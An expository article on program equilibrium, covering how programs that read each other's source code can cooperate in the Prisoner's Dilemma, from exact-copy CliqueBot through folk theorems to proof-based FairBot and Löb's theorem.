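# Cooperation between programs that does not depend on how the other program is written

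## What is a game between programs that read each other's code?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other player's program and then picks an action for its owner. Economists, computer scientists and logicians have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two self-interested players who meet only once would ordinarily both refuse to cooperate. When their programs can read each other, both can cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. The oldest construction works only if the two programs have exactly the same text. In a newer one, each program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, which also works between programs that were written separately and differently. Much of the later research concerns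 how much the programs can differ and what drawbacks come with allowing those differences.

Full access to an opponent's code is an idealisation. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) say it is unusual even among artificial agents. They study it because interacting parties usually have some information about each other, and full access is the limiting case.

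### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gives a version from computing. Two programmers each decide whether to open some of their private disk space to the public. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open.

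If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do, and the same reasoning applies to Column. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, i.e. the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both players get 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. In a repeated game, a player could punish defection in a later round, but this game is played only once.

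Some theorists have argued that reasoning alone can justify cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces one such argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. It holds that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so both should cooperate and get 2 each rather than defect and get 1 each. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and held that it requires only knowing that the other player thinks similarly, a claim that Barasz and colleagues call controversial. Games between programs do not depend on this claim, because a player's action can respond to the program the other player submitted.

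### The program game and its equilibria

In a program game, Row submits a program p and Column submits a program q. A computer runs p with the text of q as input, which yields an action p(q), and runs q with the text of p as input, which yields q(p). The players receive the payoffs listed in the payoff table for that pair of actions. Each program receives the other's code but not its output, so the choice of actions is still simultaneous.

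In Tennenholtz's definition, a program equilibrium is a pair of programs, p for Row and q for Column, such that neither player can earn more by switching to another program while the other player's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the strategies are programs. If Row replaces p with p′, q stays the same but receives the text of p′ and may respond with a different action, whereas in the ordinary game Column's action would stay fixed.

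Access to the other program's code makes no difference to a program that ignores it. Two simple examples are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, both without using their input. Two CooperateBots earn 2 each, but either owner could earn 3 by submitting DefectBot instead, so the pair is not an equilibrium. CooperateBot is not part of any program equilibrium, because any best reply to it defects. That leaves CooperateBot's owner with 0, and the owner could get at least 1 by switching to DefectBot. Two DefectBots earn 1 each and form an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects.

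If Column submits a program that cooperates only with p, and p cooperates with it, Row earns 2. Column's program would defect against any replacement for p, leaving Row with at most 1, so Row has no reason to deviate. Tennenholtz proved in this way that a cooperative equilibrium exists, using a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself (now usually called CliqueBot). Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium too, so the program game makes cooperation possible between self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it.

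### Origins

Several people arrived at this setting separately. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described an algorithm that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code matches its own, McAfee as a formula of recursion theory and Howard as a BASIC program. In 1987, Ken Binmore imagined players as machines that exchange their code before the game, though he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the setting in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz named it "program equilibrium" in 2004. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) cites McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz as the sources of the idea. The proof-based work began on LessWrong, where Vladimir Slepnev, whom *Is there only one FairBot?* identifies as the user cousin_it,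 posted a puzzle about two different programs that each search for a proof that they will act alike. He suspected that they would cooperate, but warned readers of *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) that he had been studying the subject for only four days. In an unpublished 2012 draft, he showed that two programs cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, held a workshop in April 2013 that developed the result further, and LaVictoire announced the preprint, by Barasz and colleagues, that June. The paper by LaVictoire and colleagues is essentially a shorter version of that preprint, as MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) explains.

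### How a program refers to itself, and what happens if it never stops

A program needs access to its own code if it compares that code with its opponent's or predicts how the opponent will act against it. A programmer cannot simply paste a program's full text into the program itself, because the pasted copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

A program can usually get its own text by using a quine, a program that reconstructs its text from a shorter description. The same technique works in an English instruction: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this prints the instruction itself, because the quoted part is used once as an instruction and once as text to copy. A program can do the same with a stored string, then pass the result to another routine instead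 of printing it. Kleene's recursion theorem, of 1938, generalizes this by showing that for any computation on a program's text, some program performs that computation on its own text. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for logical formulas, and Barasz and colleagues use "quining" loosely for both. The rules of the game can also give programs access to their own text. Tennenholtz's programming language has built-in names for each player's program, and he traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

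Programs that never halt are a more serious difficulty, because they never pick an action, and the payoff table gives no payoffs unless both programs do. The problem arises with the most natural idea for a cooperative program, which is to run the opponent on one's own code and copy its action. When two such programs play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither returns an action.

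Tennenholtz avoids the problem by restricting the programming language. His programs contain no loops, so they all halt, and he notes that a richer language would also work as long as every program is certain to choose an action whatever the other players submit. A player who submits a faulty program receives a very low payoff. Another solution is to allow any program but reduce a player's payoff with each step their program computes, and give zero if it runs forever.

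A program that searches for proofs is certain to halt if it considers only proofs up to a given length, because there are finitely many of them and each takes finite time to check. Barasz and colleagues mostly work without a length limit and replace programs with formulas of arithmetic. A formula X with one blank stands for an agent, and X(Y) is the sentence that results from filling the blank with the code of Y. X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true and defects if it is false. No program has to run, so the question of halting does not arise. They regard this as a convenient simplification because versions with a length limit exist for all of their agents.

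### Proving things about programs

The proof-based method uses a few ideas from logic. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a machine to check whether a text is a valid proof. For example, a rule of substitution lets us derive 2 + 0 = 2 from the axiom "x + 0 = x for every x". Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. They can be used to prove, for example, that x + y = y + x for all x and y.

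PA's statements are all about whole numbers, but any text can be turned into a number. If each character is replaced by its three-digit ASCII code, the word "if" becomes 105102. Logicians call the number that stands for a formula or program its Gödel number. The record of a program's run is also a text, so "program X, given the code of Y, cooperates" can be written as a statement about whole numbers, which PA may be able to prove. For every X, PA proves that DefectBot defects against X, and the proof doesn't depend on what X's code says. Proof has an advantage over simulation because it can sometimes establish what a program will do without stepping through its run.

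A system is sound if everything it proves is true. If PA is sound and proves that X cooperates with Y, then X does cooperate with Y, and a program can safely act on the proof. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" makes the system unsound but still consistent. The false axiom leads to no contradiction because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

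The provability operator makes it possible to express statements about PA's proofs in the language of PA itself. The expression □p, read "box p", abbreviates the arithmetical statement that some number codes a PA proof of p. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true because PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4. *A primer on provability logic* presents the rules for reasoning with the box as a separate logic, called Gödel–Löb logic (GL). "Soundness" has a different meaning there from the one above. It means that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when one replaces its variables with arithmetical sentences.

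PA cannot always prove that □p implies p, though someone who takes PA to be sound would accept the implication for any p. If p is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, PA proves that DefectBot defects but does not prove "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates", because an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, does prove the quoted statement.

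This gap can affect what a program does. In *AI cooperation in practice*, program A searches proofs up to some enormous length for one showing that A and its opponent return the same value. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. We can see that A must defect against an opponent that always defects, because if A cooperated, it would have found a proof of something false. Both programs then defect, so the statement A was trying to prove is true. A still finds no proof of it, because this argument assumes that A's proof system is correct, which the system cannot prove about itself.

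### Two properties to keep apart

Barasz and colleagues want their programs to be unexploitable and robust. A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its owner therefore never receives the payoff of 0 in the table, whatever program the other player submits. They use "robust" to mean that cooperation does not require the two programs to have identical code.

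Either property is easy to get alone. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates. CooperateBot cooperates with every program, however it is written, so DefectBot exploits it. A program that reads its opponent's code can still be exploited. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a particular string, meant as a promise of cooperation. An opponent can put the string in a comment, which the computer never executes, and then defect. Filan doubts that the strategy quite makes sense, though he thinks simple textual tricks may be better than nothing when computing power is limited.

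Two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium, even if their texts have no line in common. Each owner gets 2, so Row would need 3 to gain from switching programs. In the table, Row gets 3 only if Row's new program defects while Column's cooperates. Column's program is unexploitable, so no such replacement exists, and the same argument applies to Column. CliqueBot, the exact-copy program, is also unexploitable, but it cooperates only with itself.

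## Why is cooperation by program equality fragile?

In pseudocode, CliqueBot consists of a single comparison:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Here `my_code` stands for CliqueBot's own text, which the program can reconstruct with a quine.

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. If Row submits a different program p′, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1. The same holds for Column, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

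The only fact about p′ that the proof uses is that its text differs from CliqueBot's. Nothing p′ does can change Column's action, so no deviation can escape the punishment. For the same reason, Row loses at least 1 even by submitting a differently written program that would have cooperated, so the only best reply to CliqueBot is an exact copy of its text.

### Changes that break the match

J. V. Howard described one of the earliest programs of this kind. According to *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), he noted that adding a few spaces to the code produces a player of a different "type", although in most programming languages the spaces do not change what the program does.

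Adding a comment to one of two identical CliqueBots makes both defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Suppose Row submits CliqueBot and Column submits the same program with a comment giving the date. Each program compares the other's code with its own, and because the comment makes the two texts differ, both defect. Renaming `opponent_code` to `other_code` in only one of the programs would also make both defect.

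If two programs are written in different languages, such as C++ and Python in Critch's example, they have no chance of matching. Formulas of arithmetic have the same problem, because a formula's code number depends on the numbering scheme. For example, the word "if" is 105102 in three-digit ASCII codes, but 0906 if we number the letters of the alphabet from 01 to 26. A CliqueBot formula compares its input with its own number. Barasz and colleagues note that two CliqueBots that use different schemes would therefore defect against each other.

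In all these cases, both players get 1, so they lose the benefit of cooperation but neither exploits the other. CliqueBot also misses chances to cooperate with more flexible programs. It defects against all four programs examined in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), which can cooperate with opponents that aren't copies of themselves. One of these is FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text is different, so FairBot finds no such proof and defects too.

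### The cost of having several versions

Suppose a large population contains n equally common versions of CliqueBot, each of which recognises only itself, and programs meet at random. A program meets its own version with probability 1/n and gets 2. Otherwise it gets 1. Its average payoff is therefore

(1/n) × 2 + (1 − 1/n) × 1 = 1 + 1/n.

The average payoff is 1.5 with two versions and 1.1 with ten. Ten versions could arise just because programmers leave from zero to nine blank lines at the end of the file. With a hundred versions the average is 1.01, barely more than DefectBots get from one another. Barasz and colleagues compare such a population to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

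If the versions are not equally common, the more common ones do better. A version with a share s of the population gets 1 + s on average, so with a 60/40 split the majority version gets 1.6 and the minority version 1.4. Owners of the minority version would gain by switching to the majority version, and the population might eventually settle on a single version.

How much the fragility matters therefore depends on whether the players can agree on a text beforehand. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) discuss a similar problem in *A commitment folk theorem*. A buyer and a seller are in a real estate office that stocks many contracts, and the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the two would do so without communicating, but fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. Two companies that can exchange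 a file before the game could use CliqueBot without much trouble, but it is a poor choice for companies that write their programs separately, or that agree on a text and later update it separately.

### Can a better comparison repair it?

One repair is to give each program a list of approved texts and let it cooperate with any program on the list. The list must contain only programs that cooperate in return. If A's list includes B but B's list does not include A, then A cooperates, B defects, and A's owner gets 0. A single bad entry removes the protection CliqueBot offered. Someone has to examine each candidate before adding it, because the program has no way to do this. Barasz and colleagues object that all the relevant reasoning has to happen outside the system.

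Lists are also hard to update. Suppose A and B list each other, and A's owner adds a third program, C, to A's list. This changes A's text, so B no longer recognises A and defects. B's text has not changed, so A still cooperates with B, and A's owner gets 0. To avoid this, the owners would have to update both programs at the same time.

Another approach is to convert both texts to a standard form before comparing them. The conversion could delete comments and surplus spaces and rename the variables v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance. Versions of CliqueBot that differ only in these respects would then recognise each other if they all contain the same conversion procedure. The procedure must not delete anything that affects behaviour. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line determine which commands belong together. If the conversion removed them, two programs that act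 differently could have the same standard form, and one might exploit the other.

A standard form also removes only the differences that its designer anticipated. One programmer may write "if the texts are equal, cooperate; otherwise defect" and another "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Renaming variables and deleting comments does not make these programs identical. Because the same computation can be written in infinitely many ways, the designer could add a rule for this pair and still miss others, such as a program that compares the texts from the last character to the first.

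Comparing what programs do would be better than comparing their text. Peters and Szentes (2009) point out in *Definable and Contractible Contracts* that a program that compares texts will defect against a differently written program that computes the same thing. For example, suppose a program called Twin stores CliqueBot's text, cooperates if its opponent's code matches that text, and otherwise defects. Twin and CliqueBot choose the same action against every opponent. When they meet, Twin cooperates because CliqueBot's code matches the stored text, but CliqueBot defects because Twin's text differs from its own, so Twin's owner gets 0. CliqueBot is therefore not a behavioral agent, meaning one that provably treats alike any two opponents that provably act alike.

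A test for equal behaviour would solve this problem, but no program can carry out such a test correctly in every case. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can always tell which ones do.

If a test could always determine whether a program behaves like CooperateBot, we could use it to determine whether any program M halts. We would write a new program that ignores its opponent, runs M, and cooperates once M has finished. The new program behaves like CooperateBot if M halts, and otherwise never picks an action. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts, so the test cannot exist. A similar construction works for other behaviours, including CliqueBot's.

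The argument relies on programs that may run forever, so it does not apply to Tennenholtz's language, which has no loops. It also does not rule out a test that returns correct answers for many programs and "don't know" for the rest. A program could safely treat "don't know" as a mismatch, but it would then defect against some opponents that behave as it does.

Even a perfect test of whether two programs behave alike would leave one case unsettled. Suppose two programs with different texts each cooperate with exactly those opponents that behave as they do. Their instructions allow two outcomes. The programs may behave alike and cooperate with each other, or they may behave differently, with each cooperating with itself and defecting against the other.

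Van der Hoek and colleagues replace the test for equal behaviour with a narrower condition, such as "cooperate if the opponent cooperates with this program". They apply it to simple strategies written as decision trees, using model checking, an automated way to verify whether a system meets a stated condition. They call an outcome "coherent" if every decision in it satisfies the programs' conditions. If both programs contain the quoted condition, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If one program does the opposite of what its opponent does, no outcome is coherent. Barasz and colleagues object that this approach often yields several answers or none, so it is not an algorithm for choosing an action.

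### What equality tests can achieve

Comparing texts is useful because it can enforce a wide variety of agreements in many different games. Tennenholtz proved this in a folk theorem, a result that characterises the payoffs that equilibria can reach.

The theorem depends on how severely one player can punish another. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to when they respond as well as they can to the opponent's strategy. In our Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that it chooses between actions with fixed probabilities.

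Take any finite two-player game and any pair of mixed strategies that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's theorem, as Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, states it, is that some program equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs. Each player submits a program of this form:

```
if opponent_code == the agreed program for the opponent:
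    play my part of the agreement
else:
    play the strategy that holds the opponent to their minimax payoff
```

If both players submit the agreed programs, the programs carry out the agreement. A player who submits anything else triggers the punishment clause and gets at most their minimax payoff, so neither player gains by deviating. CliqueBot is the special case in which both programs are the same, the agreement is to cooperate, and the punishment is to defect.

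In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the agreement is that Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, independently of each other. Their expected payoffs are

Row: 1 + 2q − p  
Column: 1 + 2p − q.

Both players' expected payoffs exceed 1 as long as each cooperates more than half as often as the other. For example, if Row always cooperates and Column cooperates with probability 0.8, Row gets 1.6 and Column gets 2.2, and neither could gain by submitting another program. There are infinitely many such agreements, so the players need to settle on both an agreement and the exact text that implements it. Oesterheld notes that the more flexible programs in his paper are not enough to prove the theorem for games with any number of players.

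Kalai and colleagues extended the result to agreements in which the players coordinate their random choices. In one of their examples, each player either fights or relinquishes. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Flipping a coin to decide who fights would give them 5 each on average. If they instead choose independently, each fighting with the same probability, the best probability is 5/8, which gives them 3.125 each on average.

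The players can flip the coin without an outside party. In the construction by Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a device containing a code for the proposed plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The plan might have Row fight alone if the result is below 0.5 and Column fight alone otherwise. As long as one player picks their number uniformly at random, the other cannot influence the odds. If the plans do not match, both devices play their fallback actions, which the players choose as punishments.

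This does not require identical programs, since the numbers and fallback actions can differ. But the plans must still match exactly. Kalai and colleagues make this possible by giving each plan a single code that everyone knows in advance, so players cannot write the same plan in two different ways. In effect, the model assumes a standard form that independent programmers would lack.

Fortnow proves a folk theorem for a game in which players may submit any program but computing time lowers their payoffs. His programs contain random strings, which may differ between the programs and serve the same purpose as the numbers in the devices above. If the rest of the opponent's code is not as agreed, his program runs the opponent's program to find out its action, then picks the response that hurts the opponent most. Because the punisher responds to a known action, the punishment can be harsher than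 in Tennenholtz's construction.

Fortnow's method also works in some games that have no ordinary Nash equilibrium. In one, each player names an integer, the higher number wins 100, and a tie gives both players 50, so at least one player can always do better by naming a larger number. Fortnow has both programs name 1 if their codes match. Otherwise, each runs the other and names a number one higher than the result. Both players get nearly 50, and a player who deviates gets nothing. However, his program would also name 2 against a differently written program that names 1, even though that program poses no threat to the agreement. His program can predict what an unfamiliar opponent will do, but it uses the prediction only to punish. For this reason, Critch considers Fortnow's programs as fragile as CliqueBot.

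Peters and Szentes consider contracts that each set their owner's action according to the Gödel numbers of the other players' contracts. Their version of the punishment clause works for any number of players. If exactly one player's contract has the wrong number, everyone else takes the action that holds that player to their minimax payoff. If none or several do, they follow the agreement. The contracts must again match the expected text exactly. In the published paper, *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), Peters and Szentes also consider players with private information, and find that contracts then generally support fewer outcomes than a central authority designing the rules could achieve.

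Critch describes the agents in this work as non-computable. Some contracts that the model allows are non-computable, but Peters and Szentes point out that a machine could compute the ones they use to prove their folk theorem. The non-computable contracts matter because some of them do not depend on how the other contract is worded. For example, a player can write a contract that cooperates if the other contract is logically equivalent to a given one. But no procedure can determine for every pair of contracts whether they are equivalent, so the players, or a judge asked to enforce such a contract, might never find out what it requires.

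## How can two programs that wait for proof both cooperate?

A program can cooperate safely without determining whether two texts are equivalent. It only needs to establish that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot searches for a proof of that one statement:

```
FairBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
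```

The statement in quotation marks refers to FairBot's own code, which the program can reconstruct with a quine. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the same program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Their version goes through strings of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a valid proof. A program that has to finish also needs a limit on the length of the proofs. The case without a limit is easier to understand, so we first assume that FairBot finds a proof whenever one exists.

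PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so FairBot cooperates with it and both owners get 2. If PA is sound, it does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot and both owners get 1.

The same reasoning shows that FairBot is unexploitable. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so FairBot's owner never gets 0, however the other player writes their program.

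FairBot may still defect against an opponent that cooperates, such as one that cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this opponent always cooperates, but PA cannot prove that it cooperates, because that would amount to proving PA's own consistency. FairBot therefore defects, and its owner gets 3.

Two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium if they cooperate. Whether they cooperate is much less obvious than what FairBot does against CooperateBot or DefectBot.

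### Why most people expect defection

Two programs that simulate each other never return an action unless they sometimes cooperate without simulating, as epsilon-grounded FairBot does, so simulation does not explain how two programs that wait for proof both cooperate.

Proof search seems to have the same problem. Row and Column each run FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. Neither program contains an instruction to go first, so it seems that both will fail to find a proof and defect.

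By 2016, Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question. At first, all of them either predicted defection or predicted cooperation for a bad reason, such as that both owners would be better off. He had got it wrong himself. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several presentations, after around five minutes of discussion in small groups. About 95% expected the search to run out and the program to defect. These polls were informal, but they suggest that training in computer science does little to correct the intuition.

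Critch and colleagues describe three mistakes people make. One is to treat the game like a repeated one and try to work up from programs with short searches to programs with long ones. This fails because a FairBot's action depends on proofs about the opponent it actually faces, not about a version of it with a shorter search. Another is to conclude that either mutual cooperation or mutual defection could happen because both seem to fit the code, even though a deterministic program that halts can only do one thing.

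Löb's theorem allows a finite proof that Row's program cooperates, using a single sentence that refers to itself. The most common mistake is to assume that the proof must instead follow the two programs' searches step by step. It would then have to show that Column's program finds a proof that Row's program finds a proof, and so on, and no finite text could contain all of this.

### Löb's theorem

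Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that asserts its own provability. Such a sentence might be provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false, and nothing in its wording seems to decide between the two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Martin Löb answered the question three years later. The sentence is provable, because of a more general theorem:

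**If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.**

PA can prove "if PA proves p, then p" only for those p that it can prove anyway. Critch gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove even the modest claim "if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself. PA would then have proved a false statement if the hypothesis is false.

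Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains why the implication is not automatic in PA. PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also for larger number systems that contain extra "nonstandard" numbers. In such a system, □p could hold because a nonstandard number meets the definition of a code for a proof of p, even though the "proof" has infinitely many steps and does not establish p.

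Löb's theorem follows from the diagonal lemma and three rules about provability. The diagonal lemma guarantees that for any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "ψ has this property". Critch constructs ψ much like a quine, starting with a formula that has one blank: "Filling formula number __ with its own number produces a sentence that has the property." Filling the blank with this formula's own number gives ψ. The sentence ψ refers to itself because it attributes the property to the sentence produced by filling the formula with its own number, and that sentence is ψ.

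The three rules hold for any sentences a and b:

- If PA proves a, then PA proves □a. A machine can check the proof of a, and PA can reproduce the check.
- PA proves □(a → b) → (□a → □b). We can join a proof of "a implies b" to a proof of a, and the result is a proof of b.
- PA proves □a → □□a. PA can itself establish that whatever is provable is provably so.

To prove the theorem, assume that PA proves □p → p, and choose a sentence ψ that means "if this sentence is provable, then p". PA can then prove each of the following lines.

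| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → p) | ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p". The diagonal lemma supplies this sentence. |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → p)) | It is provable that ψ implies "if ψ is provable, then p", because PA has just proved it. |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → p) | If ψ is provable, then "if ψ is provable, then p" is provable too, because we can join the two proofs. |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □p) | If ψ is provable, and it is also provable that ψ is provable, then p is provable. This again joins two proofs. |
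| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | If ψ is provable, then it is provable that ψ is provable. |
| 6 | □ψ → □p | If ψ is provable, then p is provable. This combines lines 4 and 5. |
| 7 | □ψ → p | If ψ is provable, then p. This follows from line 6 and the assumption that □p → p. |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 is what ψ means, so PA has now proved ψ. |
| 9 | □ψ | ψ is provable, because PA has just proved it. |
| 10 | p | Lines 7 and 9 together give p. |

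The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which uses sentences such as "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese, which is what the sentence asserts. So the sentence is true, and the moon is made of cheese. With provability in place of truth, the argument stops at line 6 for most statements. To go further, PA must prove □p → p. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this when p is a statement about the moon or a false statement of arithmetic.

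A shorter proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Assume again that PA proves □p → p, and add "p is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of p, since such a proof would make p true. It therefore proves its own consistency, because adding "p is false" to PA causes a contradiction only if PA proves p. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this, so "p is false" must contradict PA's axioms, which means that PA proves p.

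Critch and colleagues find the usual proof somewhat unsatisfying because ψ is hard to relate to the programs. They conjecture that a proof could instead refer directly to itself: this is a proof of p, so p is provable, so by assumption p holds. They leave open whether anyone can make this precise.

### From the theorem to two FairBots

According to LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the institute's papers often cite Löb's theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm has to treat its own output as part of the world. FairBot is in this position because its opponent's action may depend on FairBot's.

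Suppose FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, and let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if PA proves p, so □p → p holds. PA can prove this implication from the code without first establishing whether p is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so does the copy.

DefectBot's code contains no such rule. A proof that DefectBot cooperates would not make it cooperate, so PA cannot prove the implication that Löb's theorem requires. Critch and colleagues retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work. His argument would not apply to a medicine that works or fails regardless of belief, and the theorem does not apply to DefectBot for a similar reason.

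Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot does not need an identical opponent to cooperate. The argument about the copy uses a single statement p for both programs, but Barasz and colleagues call the identity of the two programs "a tidy logical accident" and give a second proof that does not require it. Suppose Row writes a FairBot in Python and Column writes one in C++. The programs use different variable names and search the possible proofs in different orders. Let A be the statement "Row's program cooperates with Column's" and B the statement "Column's program cooperates with Row's".

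Row's program cooperates if PA proves B, and Column's cooperates if PA proves A. PA can prove both of these facts from the code, and a few more lines of proof show that both programs cooperate.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A and □A → B | If it is provable that Column's program cooperates, Row's program cooperates, and the other way round. |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | If A and B are both provable, both programs cooperate. |
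| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof that both programs cooperate yields a proof for each one separately. |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | If it is provable that both programs cooperate, then both cooperate. |
| 5 | A and B | Both programs cooperate, by Löb's theorem. |

Line 4 has the form □p → p, where p is "both programs cooperate". The self-referential sentence behind line 5 is therefore "if this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate".

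Since PA proves both A and B, Row's program finds a proof of B and cooperates, and Column's finds a proof of A and does the same, so each owner gets 2. The existence of the proofs is enough to make the programs cooperate, so the result does not depend on PA being sound. Soundness matters for the separate claim that no opponent can exploit them.

No step in the derivation compares the two programs' texts. If Column adds a comment to its program, the program's code number changes, and so do the statements that A and B abbreviate. PA can still prove both implications in line 1, and the rest of the derivation does not depend on the code. The same change would have made two CliqueBots defect. The programs can also be written in different languages, because PA can represent computations in any programming language. Critch and colleagues contrast this with Tennenholtz's approach, which relies on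 a language he designed for the purpose.

### Why the outcome is cooperation and not defection

Mutual defection also looks consistent at first, because if neither program found a proof, both would defect as programmed. The condition "cooperate if the opponent cooperates", which van der Hoek and colleagues studied, does leave both outcomes open.

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, let A and B be the statements that the first and second cooperate, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Then A is equivalent to □B, and B is equivalent to □A. *A primer on provability logic* explains that a set of equivalences like this has only one solution, up to logical equivalence, as long as every statement on the right is inside a box. In this case, A and B are both true. Whether the proofs exist is a fact of arithmetic, and Löb's theorem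 shows that they do.

Two FairBots cooperate because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and defects by default. Critch and colleagues show how much this matters by reversing the two actions. Their program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

| | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a proof that the opponent | cooperates | defects |
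| Action if it finds one | cooperate | defect |
| Action if it does not | defect | cooperate |
| Result against a copy of itself | both get 2 | both get 1 |

When CUPOD plays a copy of itself, a proof that it defects would make it defect. This implication again has the form □p → p, so Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, and both copies find it and defect. People who expect the search to run out are again wrong, because they predict cooperation.

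CUPOD, which gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, does worse against its own copy than FairBot does against its own. According to Critch and colleagues, many readers expected CUPOD to achieve mutual cooperation more easily because it seems friendlier. If its proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, whereas FairBot sometimes does.

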